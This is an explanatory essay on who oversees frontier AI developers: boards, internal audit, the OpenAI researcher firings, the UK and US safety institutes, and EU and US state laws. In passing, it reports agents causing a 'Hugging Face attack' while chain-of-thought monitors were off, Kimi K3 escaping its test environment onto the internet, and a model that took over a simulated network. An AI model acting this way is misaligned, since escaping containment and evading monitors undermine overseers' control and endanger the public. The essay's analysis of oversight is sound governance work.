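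The founders and employees both have a lot of money at stake. Each founder's shares are worth more than $20 billion, and the company's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each. If delaying a model cut the share price by a tenth, the average employee would lose over $4 million on paper. The founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth, which may weaken their personal financial motive, though they might still want the money for their causes.

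Founder control has one advantage for safety. Outside investors have few ways to replace Anthropic's board, so they can't easily force the company to release a model its founders think is dangerous. Founder control offers less protection if the founders misjudge the danger.

The trustees and directors may also lack the knowledge to challenge the founders on technical questions. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body" (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). The board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan presumably knows how a regulated industry handles dangerous products, but neither man is known for alignment research. To judge whether a model has hidden aims, for example,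 they would depend on experts, most of whom work for the executives the committee is meant to check. There seems to be no testimony like Kolter's about the trust, so outsiders can't tell whether the trustees have ever opposed Anthropic's leaders over safety.

### The removal and return of Sam Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI's directors, who had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, used the strongest power a board has and dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had lost their confidence. Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's own staff, many of whom held valuable equity, campaigned for his return. Five days later he was chief executive again, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* recounts these events.

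OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they could not run the company without its staff and its investors' money. Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, assured worried investors and clients at the time that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. Anthropic's trustees are further removed from the company's finances than most directors. But if they forced out Dario Amodei, staff could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did, and the trustees would have no better way to keep them.

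The episode was an imperfect test of safety oversight, because the directors did not say they were stopping a dangerous model. Safety was still part of the background. Courthouse News reported that the jury in the 2026 trial watched depositions in which former directors said they had raised concerns about OpenAI's safety processes. A board that had publicly explained a specific danger might have kept the support of more staff.

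The power to delay a release is probably easier to use than the power to dismiss an executive, because investors and staff can tolerate a month's delay and nobody loses a job. This may be why OpenAI's committee could delay models without causing a crisis. Still, the committee's power depends on what would happen if an executive ignored it. The board might then have to dismiss that executive, and when it dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, he was reinstated within days.

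### Internal audit

Part-time directors get much of their information from the executives they oversee. Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, proposes internal audit as a remedy in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023). Internal audit is common in banks and other listed companies. Schuett defines it as a team that evaluates how well a company's risk management, controls and governance work. The team is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board, usually through its audit committee.

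Schuett explains the place of internal audit with the Three Lines Model, a common way of dividing responsibility for risk. The teams that make and sell the product are responsible for managing its risks. Specialists in areas such as security and compliance support and challenge those teams. Internal auditors stay out of daily operations and tell the board whether the other two groups are doing their work properly. At a frontier company, safety staff who test models and advise on releases would mostly be among the specialists, and the auditors would examine how they work.

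An auditor can do many useful checks with little knowledge of alignment. OpenAI has acknowledged that its chain-of-thought monitors did not run on the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack. An auditor could have compared a list of current evaluations with a list of monitored ones and reported the gap to the board. At Anthropic, reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings about flawed training environments. An auditor could have asked someone else to review a sample of the dismissed warnings.

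Schuett expects internal audit to find ineffective practices and give directors a more accurate picture of risk. It could also be a contact point for whistleblowers, giving a worried researcher a second route to the board. In other industries, studies have linked internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention and financial results. These are mostly correlations, and well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors.

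He also concedes that internal audit adds friction, because people have to document their work and answer questions. In a company that retrains models every few weeks, they may come to see the auditors as an obstacle. He adds that senior management can capture the auditors. Reporting to the board doesn't help much if, for example, executives influence the auditors' budget or their next jobs.

Finally, auditors may not recognise ineffective practices. An auditor can confirm that the safety team ran its deception detector on every model without realising that the detector doesn't work. This is Wentworth's problem of the client who cannot judge the expert, and hiring auditors only passes it on to them. Schuett concludes that internal audit might not be enough, but that companies should not skip such an obvious first step.

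*AI Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 paper by Charlotte Stix and colleagues, makes a related proposal for models that a company uses or tests itself before any release. An internal deployment team would oversee this use from day to day, and an internal deployment oversight board would sit above the team. The Hugging Face attack is a good argument for something like this, since the agents did their damage before the release review that most safety procedures lead up to. But both bodies would be inside the company, and an oversight board that answered only to the chief executive could not overrule him.

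### What safety frameworks promise about oversight

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the non-profit SaferAI checked how much of this companies have put in writing. In December 2025, they graded twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They recorded a score, supporting quotations and reasons for each company on each criterion.

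Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34 percent, and the Canadian company Cohere had the lowest, 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that followed the group's best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

| Area | Median score | Score from copying the best practice on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Governance of risk | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment of risk | 21% | 54% |
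| Identification of risk | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation of risk | 17% | 39% |

The four figures in the last column average 54 percent, the same as the overall figure, so the four areas appear to be weighted equally. Governance, which covers decision-making, audit and board oversight, has by far the largest gap between what companies typically promise and what at least one of them has promised. Companies could close much of that gap without new research, since other industries developed these practices long ago.

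Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit. Only Anthropic described a dedicated risk executive in any detail, and it scored 75 percent on that measure. Three companies mentioned a similar role and scored 25 percent, and the median was zero. Many frameworks also say that the company "may consider" major steps such as a pause, but do not make clear who makes the final decision or who can veto it.

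The study grades what companies have written, and their practice can be better or worse. OpenAI's April 2025 framework predates its restructuring and, as Not For Private Gain notes, does not mention that the Safety and Security Committee can stop a release, so a grade based on it leaves out the most useful check OpenAI has. Anthropic's grade may have been too generous, because Anthropic dropped its written promise to pause about two months after the study. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that they mainly checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and that scoring involved subjective judgement.

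### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Formal routes to the board are of little use if staff think they could be dismissed for using them or for talking to outsiders. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had led the 2025 paper on monitoring models' chains of thought. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the non-profit evaluator, when it investigated the Hugging Face attack. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system's risks are acceptable.

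The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times ran as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. During the summer, Balesni and colleagues drafted a proposal that companies agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot read. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says OpenAI authorised him to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, and that he gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets. Korbak had complained internally that METR would not get enough access for its investigation.

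On 1 September the news site The Information published a story about Astra's design, and within weeks OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some had used disappearing messages on Signal with an outside researcher. OpenAI dismissed all three a week later.

Neither side disputes that OpenAI dismissed the researchers after an internal investigation, or that they had raised safety concerns before it. OpenAI confirms that it had not approved the use of Signal, though it says this was not the only reason for the dismissals. The two sides disagree about what, if anything, the researchers did wrong and about OpenAI's motive.

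The researchers say nobody told them in writing what information they had mishandled. Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that the reason for his firing was how he had communicated with METR, and Balesni says he heard that he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. Wang says the stated reason for hers was that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. The three write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that she had been given the access for recruiting, had asked for its removal, and reported it within minutes when she accidentally opened a sensitive message. All three deny leaking anything. Balesni wrote that he believed OpenAI had fired them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI", according to NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI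 Safety Warnings*.

OpenAI's research leaders replied that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what their letter described. They said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) printed the full statement. OpenAI told NPR, whose report KJZZ carried, that each had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It told the Journal that Wang's access to the email account was not itself a problem.

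OpenAI has not published its evidence, so nobody outside can check the central claim. The company had tolerated open criticism for some time, which counts in its favour. Korbak had written publicly that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so. The dismissals followed a search for a leak, which any company with valuable secrets might have carried out. On the other hand, OpenAI's explanations were vague, and two of the three people dismissed had worked closely with the outsiders whose access had caused friction inside the company. Both accounts could be partly true, because a company can find a real breach of a real rule and still be stricter with an employee who has been a nuisance.

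In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz accepts that OpenAI may have legal and ethical reasons for saying so little. He adds that most outside commentators believed the researchers, partly because of OpenAI's record. Leopold Aschenbrenner, an earlier employee, says OpenAI dismissed him on a pretext after he took security concerns to the board.

The dismissals could discourage warnings even if OpenAI was right about the breach. Korbak says former colleagues told him they are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside organisations. This is second-hand, but the fear would be reasonable, since staff know that three colleagues were dismissed over an alleged breach but don't know exactly what is prohibited. The researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations and was still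 committed to bringing in outside assessors. The researchers had addressed their letter to the Safety and Security Committee, among others, but OpenAI's public reply came from its research leaders.

### What the law protects

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Frontier developers may not retaliate against them for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with officers and directors at least every quarter.

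The Act protects reports to California's attorney general, to federal authorities, to a person with authority over the employee, and to certain colleagues who can investigate or correct the problem. Independent evaluators such as METR are not on that list, so a warning sent to them would not have this protection. The Act also does not cover every concern. Many researchers take a gradual loss of readable reasoning seriously, but it may not yet amount to a specific and substantial danger.

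The Act could help most when a company has mixed motives for dismissing someone. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for a legitimate reason. It could no longer just point to a broken rule that it usually overlooks. In their letter, the three researchers appeal to OpenAI's mission and working norms and make no claim under the Act. A lawsuit would come too late to stop a release, since courts take months or years and the model might be on sale within weeks.

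### Pressure from many employees at once

A company can dismiss three researchers much more easily than several hundred. In July 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, staff at the leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking for a slowdown in developing the most advanced systems so that safety work could catch up. Wang, who coined "pacing" in this sense, put the number of signatures at 1,386 and guessed that the signatories made up 8 to 10 percent of all employees at frontier companies. According to the dismissed researchers, 394 of them worked at OpenAI.

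The letter was addressed mainly to governments. Wang described it as a request for the American government to pace AI development, which suggests that many signatories did not expect their own leaders to slow down alone. In September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and publicly warned that some of his colleagues thought AI might wipe out humanity. Soon afterwards Amodei and Altman endorsed the idea of pacing.

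It's hard to tell how much of this was due to the letter. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack had alarmed the public in the meantime, and it had alarmed Coxon too. A chief executive also risks little by endorsing a slowdown that depends on everyone else slowing down. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's filing for investors that the company will not slow down alone, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to use AI to speed up its own research.

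Staff have the most power when they might leave, because a frontier company can't quickly replace the people who know how to train its models. OpenAI's employees used that power in 2023 to bring back the chief executive the board had removed. Staff could in principle use it to stop a release, but they would risk their own money. Anthropic's employees could sell at most a tenth of their shares on the first day of trading, so most of their wealth still depends on how fast investors expect the company to grow.

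## Government institutes that fund and carry out safety research

The staff who signed "Pacing the Frontier" appealed to governments that already employ people to test frontier models. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, grew out of safety institutes that the two governments announced in November 2023. Both test companies' unreleased models under voluntary agreements. By late 2026 the British institute had about eight times as much money as the American centre, which had no permanent director and had largely stopped publishing its results.

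### How an institute examines a model

To test a model, an institute needs access to it. Companies usually grant access shortly before a release by letting testers send requests to the model remotely. Testers may also ask for a version with some safeguards switched off, because they learn little from a refusal about what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards. They don't need permission to test an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, but once such a model is public, nobody can recall it to fix the problems testers find.

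In April 2026, UK AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview on a simulated company network that an attacker could take over in 32 steps. UK AISI estimated that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Nobody was defending the network, so the result suggests that the model could take over a small, weakly defended network, but not that it could beat an alert security team.

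Other tests examine a model's safeguards. In July, UK AISI and the American centre jointly assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In a letter to the US commerce secretary, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) quotes their finding that its safeguards "did not prevent it from attempting" to develop exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations. He adds that the model escaped from its test environment onto the open internet during another organisation's test in August. Testing whether the model refuses harmful requests would not have revealed that problem, because nobody had asked it to escape.

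After the tests, the institute tells the company what it found, and the company decides whether to change the model. Officials can also brief ministers, who can respond without changing the model, for example by telling hospitals and banks to fix the kind of flaw the model exploits. The institute then has to decide how much to publish. Other researchers can't check a method they haven't seen, but a full account of how a model broke into a network could help criminals.

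An institute can also pay outsiders to do research. It has more control over this than over testing, because it can choose the questions and allocate the money without any company's permission.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

UK AISI is part of Britain's science department, DSIT, which gave it £66 million for 2025/26 and plans to give it £60 million a year for the next four years. If inflation is 2 percent a year, the last of those payments would buy about 6 percent less than the first. The plan runs past the next general election, due by August 2029, but a new government could change it.

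The institute had more than 100 technical staff in 2025. It advertised salaries of up to £145,000 for its most senior researchers, more than half of which was an allowance on top of normal civil service pay. It has close ties to the rest of government. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. A former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British agency that intercepts communications, became its interim director in September 2025.

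In July 2025, UK AISI launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for outside research. Its partners include Canada's AI safety institute, the charity Schmidt Sciences, Amazon's cloud computing business and Anthropic. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, and Amazon also provides computing power. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and had awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries.

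The fund supports work in fields that a company has little commercial reason to pay for, such as game theory and computational complexity theory. Complexity theorists study, for example, when a checker with little computing power can verify the answers of a much more powerful machine. People face a similar difficulty when they supervise an AI system more capable than themselves. Even if this research succeeds, it may take years to affect a product. Most of the first recipients have had less than a year to work, so it is too early to judge the fund by its results.

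OpenAI has supplied about a fifth of the money, which raises the same concern as drug companies' sponsorship of medical studies. The risk is smaller here because UK AISI chooses which research to fund, and sponsors don't design the studies or write their conclusions. But if the institute comes to rely on companies' money, it may hesitate to fund research that could embarrass them.

UK AISI also runs a smaller £5 million Challenge Fund for research on preventing misuse and protecting critical systems. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* reports a maximum grant of £200,000, so the fund could pay for at least 25 projects.

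### A smaller American centre

The US AI Safety Institute has been renamed twice. In June 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce announced in *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that the institute would become the "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because President Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

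CAISSI receives $10 million a year, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, published on 8 November 2026. If each employee costs $250,000 a year, including benefits and office space, that budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing power or grants. Its parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), may have little to spare. A 2024 Washington Post investigation, cited by Fortune (2026), found that NIST had too few staff in important technical areas and many buildings in poor condition.

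The centre has also lost two directors. Collin Burns, an AI researcher, took over in April 2026 and left within days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed him after realising he had worked for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July. Khanna cites reports that the White House forced him out too, but the Commerce Department gave no reason for his departure. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, has since also served as acting director.

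On 2 June, Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that gave other agencies much of the responsibility for testing models' hacking abilities. He told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop a classified benchmark. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Companies may then give the government up to 30 days' access before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The Commerce Department has a consulting role through the head of NIST.

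This benchmark measures only hacking ability, so a model could stay below the threshold and still have a serious alignment problem. The hypothetical model described earlier, whose written reasoning no longer explains its actions, might never qualify for this kind of testing.

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. NIST still put the joint assessment of Kimi K3 on its website in July, so the pause was not total. But Khanna complained in August that the centre no longer published its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The administration had told the centre in its own AI Action Plan to study these and publish "as appropriate".

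In November, the Associated Press found that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials also said that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, so outsiders don't know whether the office can change the centre's findings.

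Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI. Its head is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who has a background in corporate law and financial regulation. The other leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. They report to the president and his chief of staff, and have 120 days to write a report on the risks and opportunities of AI and the role the government should play, due around the start of February 2027. The force is not a research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, so it will depend on others for technical evidence.

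In November the Justice Department announced its own task force to coordinate law enforcement involving AI and serve as the department's main contact with Clayton's group (Bracewell, *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026). On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met six companies that had signed a voluntary safety accord in September. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company agreed that by the end of December it would form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety, and that it would have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Because the companies will hire the auditors themselves, the arrangement does little to answer critics who ask what government testers are for.

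### What a public institute can offer

A government institute has no model to sell, but its government may still want AI companies to do well. UK AISI's £240 million over four years comes from a £2 billion settlement for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's plan to expand the use and development of AI. The same settlement provides up to £500 million for a new Sovereign AI Unit, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Ministers who have promised growth from AI might not welcome a report in favour of slowing AI down. Still, they have much less at stake in one company's next release than that company's executives do.

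Governments also know things that companies don't. To judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon, testers need to know which steps are difficult, and some of that knowledge is classified. The American centre leads a task force with experts from agencies including the NSA and the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Access to classified knowledge is a strong argument for government testing of misuse but a weak one for government oversight of alignment, because no agency has classified knowledge that would show whether a model hides its aims.

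Elected politicians can question a public institute, whereas a company can usually ignore their questions unless they have the legal power to compel answers. Members of both American parties have done this. In June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let the centre publish its research where possible, arguing that open findings help other researchers and American companies (*CAISI Letter*, 2026). Khanna, a Democrat, asked the Commerce Department to explain by 1 September why the centre had changed directors and stopped publishing. Two months after that deadline, despite these requests, the centre still had no permanent director and was still not publishing.

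Public money may be most useful for research that no company has much reason to fund. A public funder can support research before a product causes trouble, and it can pay for work that benefits every developer or no company's customers. It can also support people who doubt the companies' plans, as UK AISI did when its own researchers wrote the sceptical paper on automated alignment research. The institute doesn't have to persuade a chief executive before funding such work, although ministers still control its total budget.

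### Pay and access

Critics doubt that governments can hire good enough people for this work. UK AISI's top advertised salary is about $190,000, and ordinary American federal salaries stop just short of $200,000. Chen and colleagues paid human researchers $150 an hour in the Anthropic study, which would come to $270,000 for 1,800 hours of work. Shares make the gap far larger, since the average Anthropic employee holds an estimated $44 million of them. Even the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, says in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* that the federal government lacked the staff, mandate and technical capacity to foresee trends such as AI's growing demand for energy.

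Some researchers will accept lower pay for work they consider important, especially if they can examine several companies' models and don't have to defend any of them. Burns, for example, took the job in Washington after working at a frontier company. If the Washington Post is right about why he left, the government lost him because of politics rather than pay. An institute can also hire people for a year or two, or pay university researchers through grants, but it may struggle to keep enough permanent staff to notice when a company's evidence is incomplete.

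Dependence on voluntary access is a more serious weakness. In his June order, Trump explicitly ruled out using it to create a licensing requirement, so an American company can decline federal testing. It could also offer access too late, or withhold the training records that would explain a strange result. Thirty days is enough to run many attacks on a simulated network, but probably too short to find out why a model's reasoning has become less informative, which might require training a comparison model.

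Companies have so far had reasons to cooperate. Government testers offer expertise that companies can't easily buy, and a favourable assessment may reassure customers. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* reported in July that the American centre works with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. But the agreements are politically awkward. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* reports that in May the department posted details of its testing arrangements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, then took the page down. The main problem with voluntary access is that a company with something serious to hide has the most reason to refuse it, and only a law could remove that option.

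### Secrecy and closeness to the White House

Some secrecy helps government institutes test models. Developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen, so a hidden benchmark gives a more reliable score than a public one. An institute may also need to withhold details of a dangerous attack. But neither reason justifies hiding every conclusion. The institutes could report that Kimi K3's safeguards had failed while leaving out instructions that criminals could use, and they could do the same for an American model.

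If the results stay secret, outsiders can't tell whether the testers found nothing or officials suppressed what they found. The AI evaluation specialist Rumman Chowdhury told Fortune that she feared evaluations would become "another political tool that the administration wants to own and wield". An administration could hide bad results for a company it likes, or publicise minor faults in one it dislikes. In June, the Commerce Department, which houses the centre, temporarily imposed export restrictions affecting Anthropic after a dispute over the company's models and the Pentagon. There is no public evidence that the centre's tests played any part, but a company in Anthropic's position might still hesitate to give the department more access than required.

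The Associated Press reports that some people take the opposing view of the new arrangement. They think a small centre deep inside the Commerce Department has little influence, and that being closer to the president could bring it more money and attention. An institute can be close to political leaders and still publish critical research, as the British institute does while one of its leaders advises the prime minister.

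An invented example illustrates the American centre's trade-off between accurate reporting and influence. Suppose the centre reports 90 percent of its serious findings accurately and the government acts on 20 percent of those, or 18 percent of all serious findings. If closeness to the White House raised the share acted on from 20 to 50 percent, the government would act on more serious findings overall as long as the centre still reported more than 36 percent of them accurately.

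That leaves a lot of room for interference, which makes the argument for closeness stronger than it may first appear. But officials would be most tempted to suppress findings that called for an expensive delay or embarrassed an ally, and some of these would be the most serious. When a finding stays unpublished, customers, state governments and other researchers can't act on it either. The centre would benefit more from closeness to the White House if it could publish its main conclusions without permission and the White House could not dismiss its director for an unwelcome result. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, has called for a law making the centre a permanent part of NIST. That might help with funding, but it would not by itself give the centre either protection.

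### The Atomic Energy Commission

The United States has already made one government body responsible for both promoting a dangerous technology and judging its safety. From 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to encourage companies to build nuclear power stations, decide whether the stations were safe enough to license, and fund much of the research used in those decisions.

By the late 1960s companies were ordering much larger reactors, and some engineers doubted that the emergency cooling systems would keep the fuel from melting if a large pipe broke. Milton Shaw, who ran the AEC's reactor development division, oversaw its research on this question. Shaw was an experienced engineer from the navy's reactor programme, and his priority was the breeder reactor, a new type that produces more fuel than it consumes. Researchers at the national laboratories complained that he was underfunding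 work on the safety of the reactors companies were already building. His position was much like that of an AI executive who is responsible for both developing the next model and finding faults in the current one.

In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, most of the emergency cooling water failed to reach the simulated core. The equipment differed a good deal from a full-sized reactor, but the tests cast doubt on the calculations the AEC relied on. At long public hearings that began in 1972, some of the AEC's own experts admitted doubts about its official position. In 1973 its new chair, Dixy Lee Ray, took safety research away from Shaw's division, and he left. The next year Congress abolished the AEC. Regulation went to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had its own research office, and the development of nuclear technology went to another agency.

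Safety was one of several reasons for the split. After the 1973 oil crisis, Congress also wanted an agency that would develop many sources of energy, and the industry was unhappy with slow licensing. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and the presidential commission that investigated found that some of the AEC's promotional attitude had survived at the NRC despite the split. The NRC had inherited staff from the AEC. More recently, critics have accused the NRC of being so cautious that it discourages useful reactors. In 2024 Congress told it to rewrite its mission so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power.

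The AEC's history is a reason to worry about the Super Intelligence Force, whose leaders have to both keep America ahead in AI and assess the technology's risks. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". If the force also gains control over CAISI's research and publications, officials whose main job is to keep America ahead will decide which warnings other people see. Britain has a milder version of the same conflict, because DSIT promotes AI and also controls UK AISI's budget.

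A compromised AI institute would have less power to misuse than the AEC had. The AEC could refuse a company permission to run a reactor, while CAISSI and UK AISI cannot stop a release. The AEC also ran laboratories that could build and test reactors, whereas AI institutes depend on companies for access to the most capable models. But AI institutes do decide which safety research to fund and which doubts to make public, and the AEC's trouble began with those decisions. Ray changed who made the AEC's funding decisions more than a year before Congress broke up the agency. Governments could likewise give their institutes separate research budgets and control over publication without a new law, and a company's board could do the same for its safety team.

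## Laws and proposals that would put the state in charge

UK AISI and CAISI cannot make a company hand over a model or postpone a release. The European Union and three American states have passed laws that give other public bodies some power over frontier companies. Some proposals go much further and would have governments direct alignment research or run the most advanced AI projects themselves.

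### What the laws demand

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models sold in the Union. Developers of the most capable models must also test them, assess and reduce systemic risks (severe, large-scale risks such as loss of control), and report serious incidents.

In the United States, California acted first with its Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a risk assessment with each new frontier model and, every three months, send the state an assessment of the risks from internal use, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. New York and Illinois then passed similar laws, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three as sharing one template.

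| Law | In force | Distinctive power or duty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | The European Commission can test a model and take it off the market | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Developers must follow their own published frameworks | $1 million per violation |
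| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Developers must report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027, audits from 2028 | Developers with revenue above $500 million need a yearly outside audit | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| California SB 813 | 1 January 2027, criteria due by January 2028 | The state approves organisations that assess AI risks, but hiring one is voluntary | None for developers |
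| California AB 1405 | Registry due by January 2029 | AI auditors must register and avoid conflicts of interest | Removal from the registry and referral to the attorney general |

The American fines are small for a frontier company. In the earlier hypothetical example, delaying a release cost a company $1 billion, a thousand times the largest fine for a first violation in any of the three states. The European maximum is much higher, at $1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of $50 billion. But a company of that size facing the same delay could still expect to save money by breaking the rules, unless it thought the chance of a maximum fine was above two-thirds.

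### How far the laws reach into research

The American laws mostly govern documents, incidents and audits, and leave safety research to the companies, so governments oversee less of that research than a reader of these laws might assume. The EU's law goes further, at least as written.

No American law tells a company which alignment questions to study. SB 53 makes developers explain how they manage catastrophic risks, which a California Assembly analysis describes as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A company that had ignored such a risk would have to admit it, but the law lets developers choose their own standards. The EU's requirement to test for systemic risks gives a safety team a legal argument for certain projects, though a company could comply by measuring how often a model misbehaves without studying why. Governments have more influence over research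 they commission themselves. California Governor Gavin Newsom recently signed an executive order calling for research into a "kill switch" for rogue AI agents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

The laws have even less effect on staff and computing power. Under the EU's code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, management should give the people responsible for systemic risk enough staff, money and computing power, but the code sets no amounts. SB 53 could make a promise like OpenAI's 20 percent for alignment enforceable if the company wrote it into its framework, which gives companies a reason to leave such promises out.

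Under several of the laws, outsiders judge a company's work. In Illinois, the yearly audit checks compliance, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). An outside auditor could therefore miss that a test doesn't work, as an internal one could.

California's SB 813 comes closer to having the state judge research. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state will consider whether an organisation can assess a model's risks and identify suitable measurements and methods. Working groups on the standards must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. A company may pay for its own assessment, but the payment can't depend on the result. Courts hearing a claim that a model caused harm may take such an assessment into account, which gives companies some reason to commission one.

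AB 1405 is meant to keep auditors independent, but lawmakers weakened it as they amended it. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final version only bars them from seeking or accepting one during the audit, according to the successive texts in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An auditor hoping for a job at a frontier company could therefore write a lenient report and apply as soon as the audit ends.

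The European Commission can test a model itself if the company's documents are insufficient or if it suspects a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. It could use this power to check whether a model's written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. It can then require the company to reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU. None of the American state laws lets an official block a release in advance.

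But the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Commission may therefore have no power over a dangerous experiment in San Francisco, and a company could keep a model out of Europe and continue its research. The Commission's powers are also only a few months old, and there seems to be no public case yet of it fining a frontier developer or restricting one of its models.

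All these governments have more power over who sees safety information. Developers must publish some of it, report incidents and, in California, protect certain whistleblowers. The California assessments of risk from internal use are confidential, so officials may learn about a problem that other researchers never hear about.

In the hypothetical case of the model whose reasoning no longer explains its actions, California might learn of the problem from a quarterly assessment but could not order the company to train a comparison model. The Commission could investigate once the model was on sale in Europe, but until then the company would decide whether to look for the cause.

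### California's rules meet the Hugging Face attack

SB 53 requires companies to follow their own frameworks, so its effect depends heavily on how clearly they word them. The first public dispute about the law came in February 2026, within weeks of its taking effect, when a watchdog group, the Midas Project, claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI said it had complied, and the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, according to Fortune (2026).

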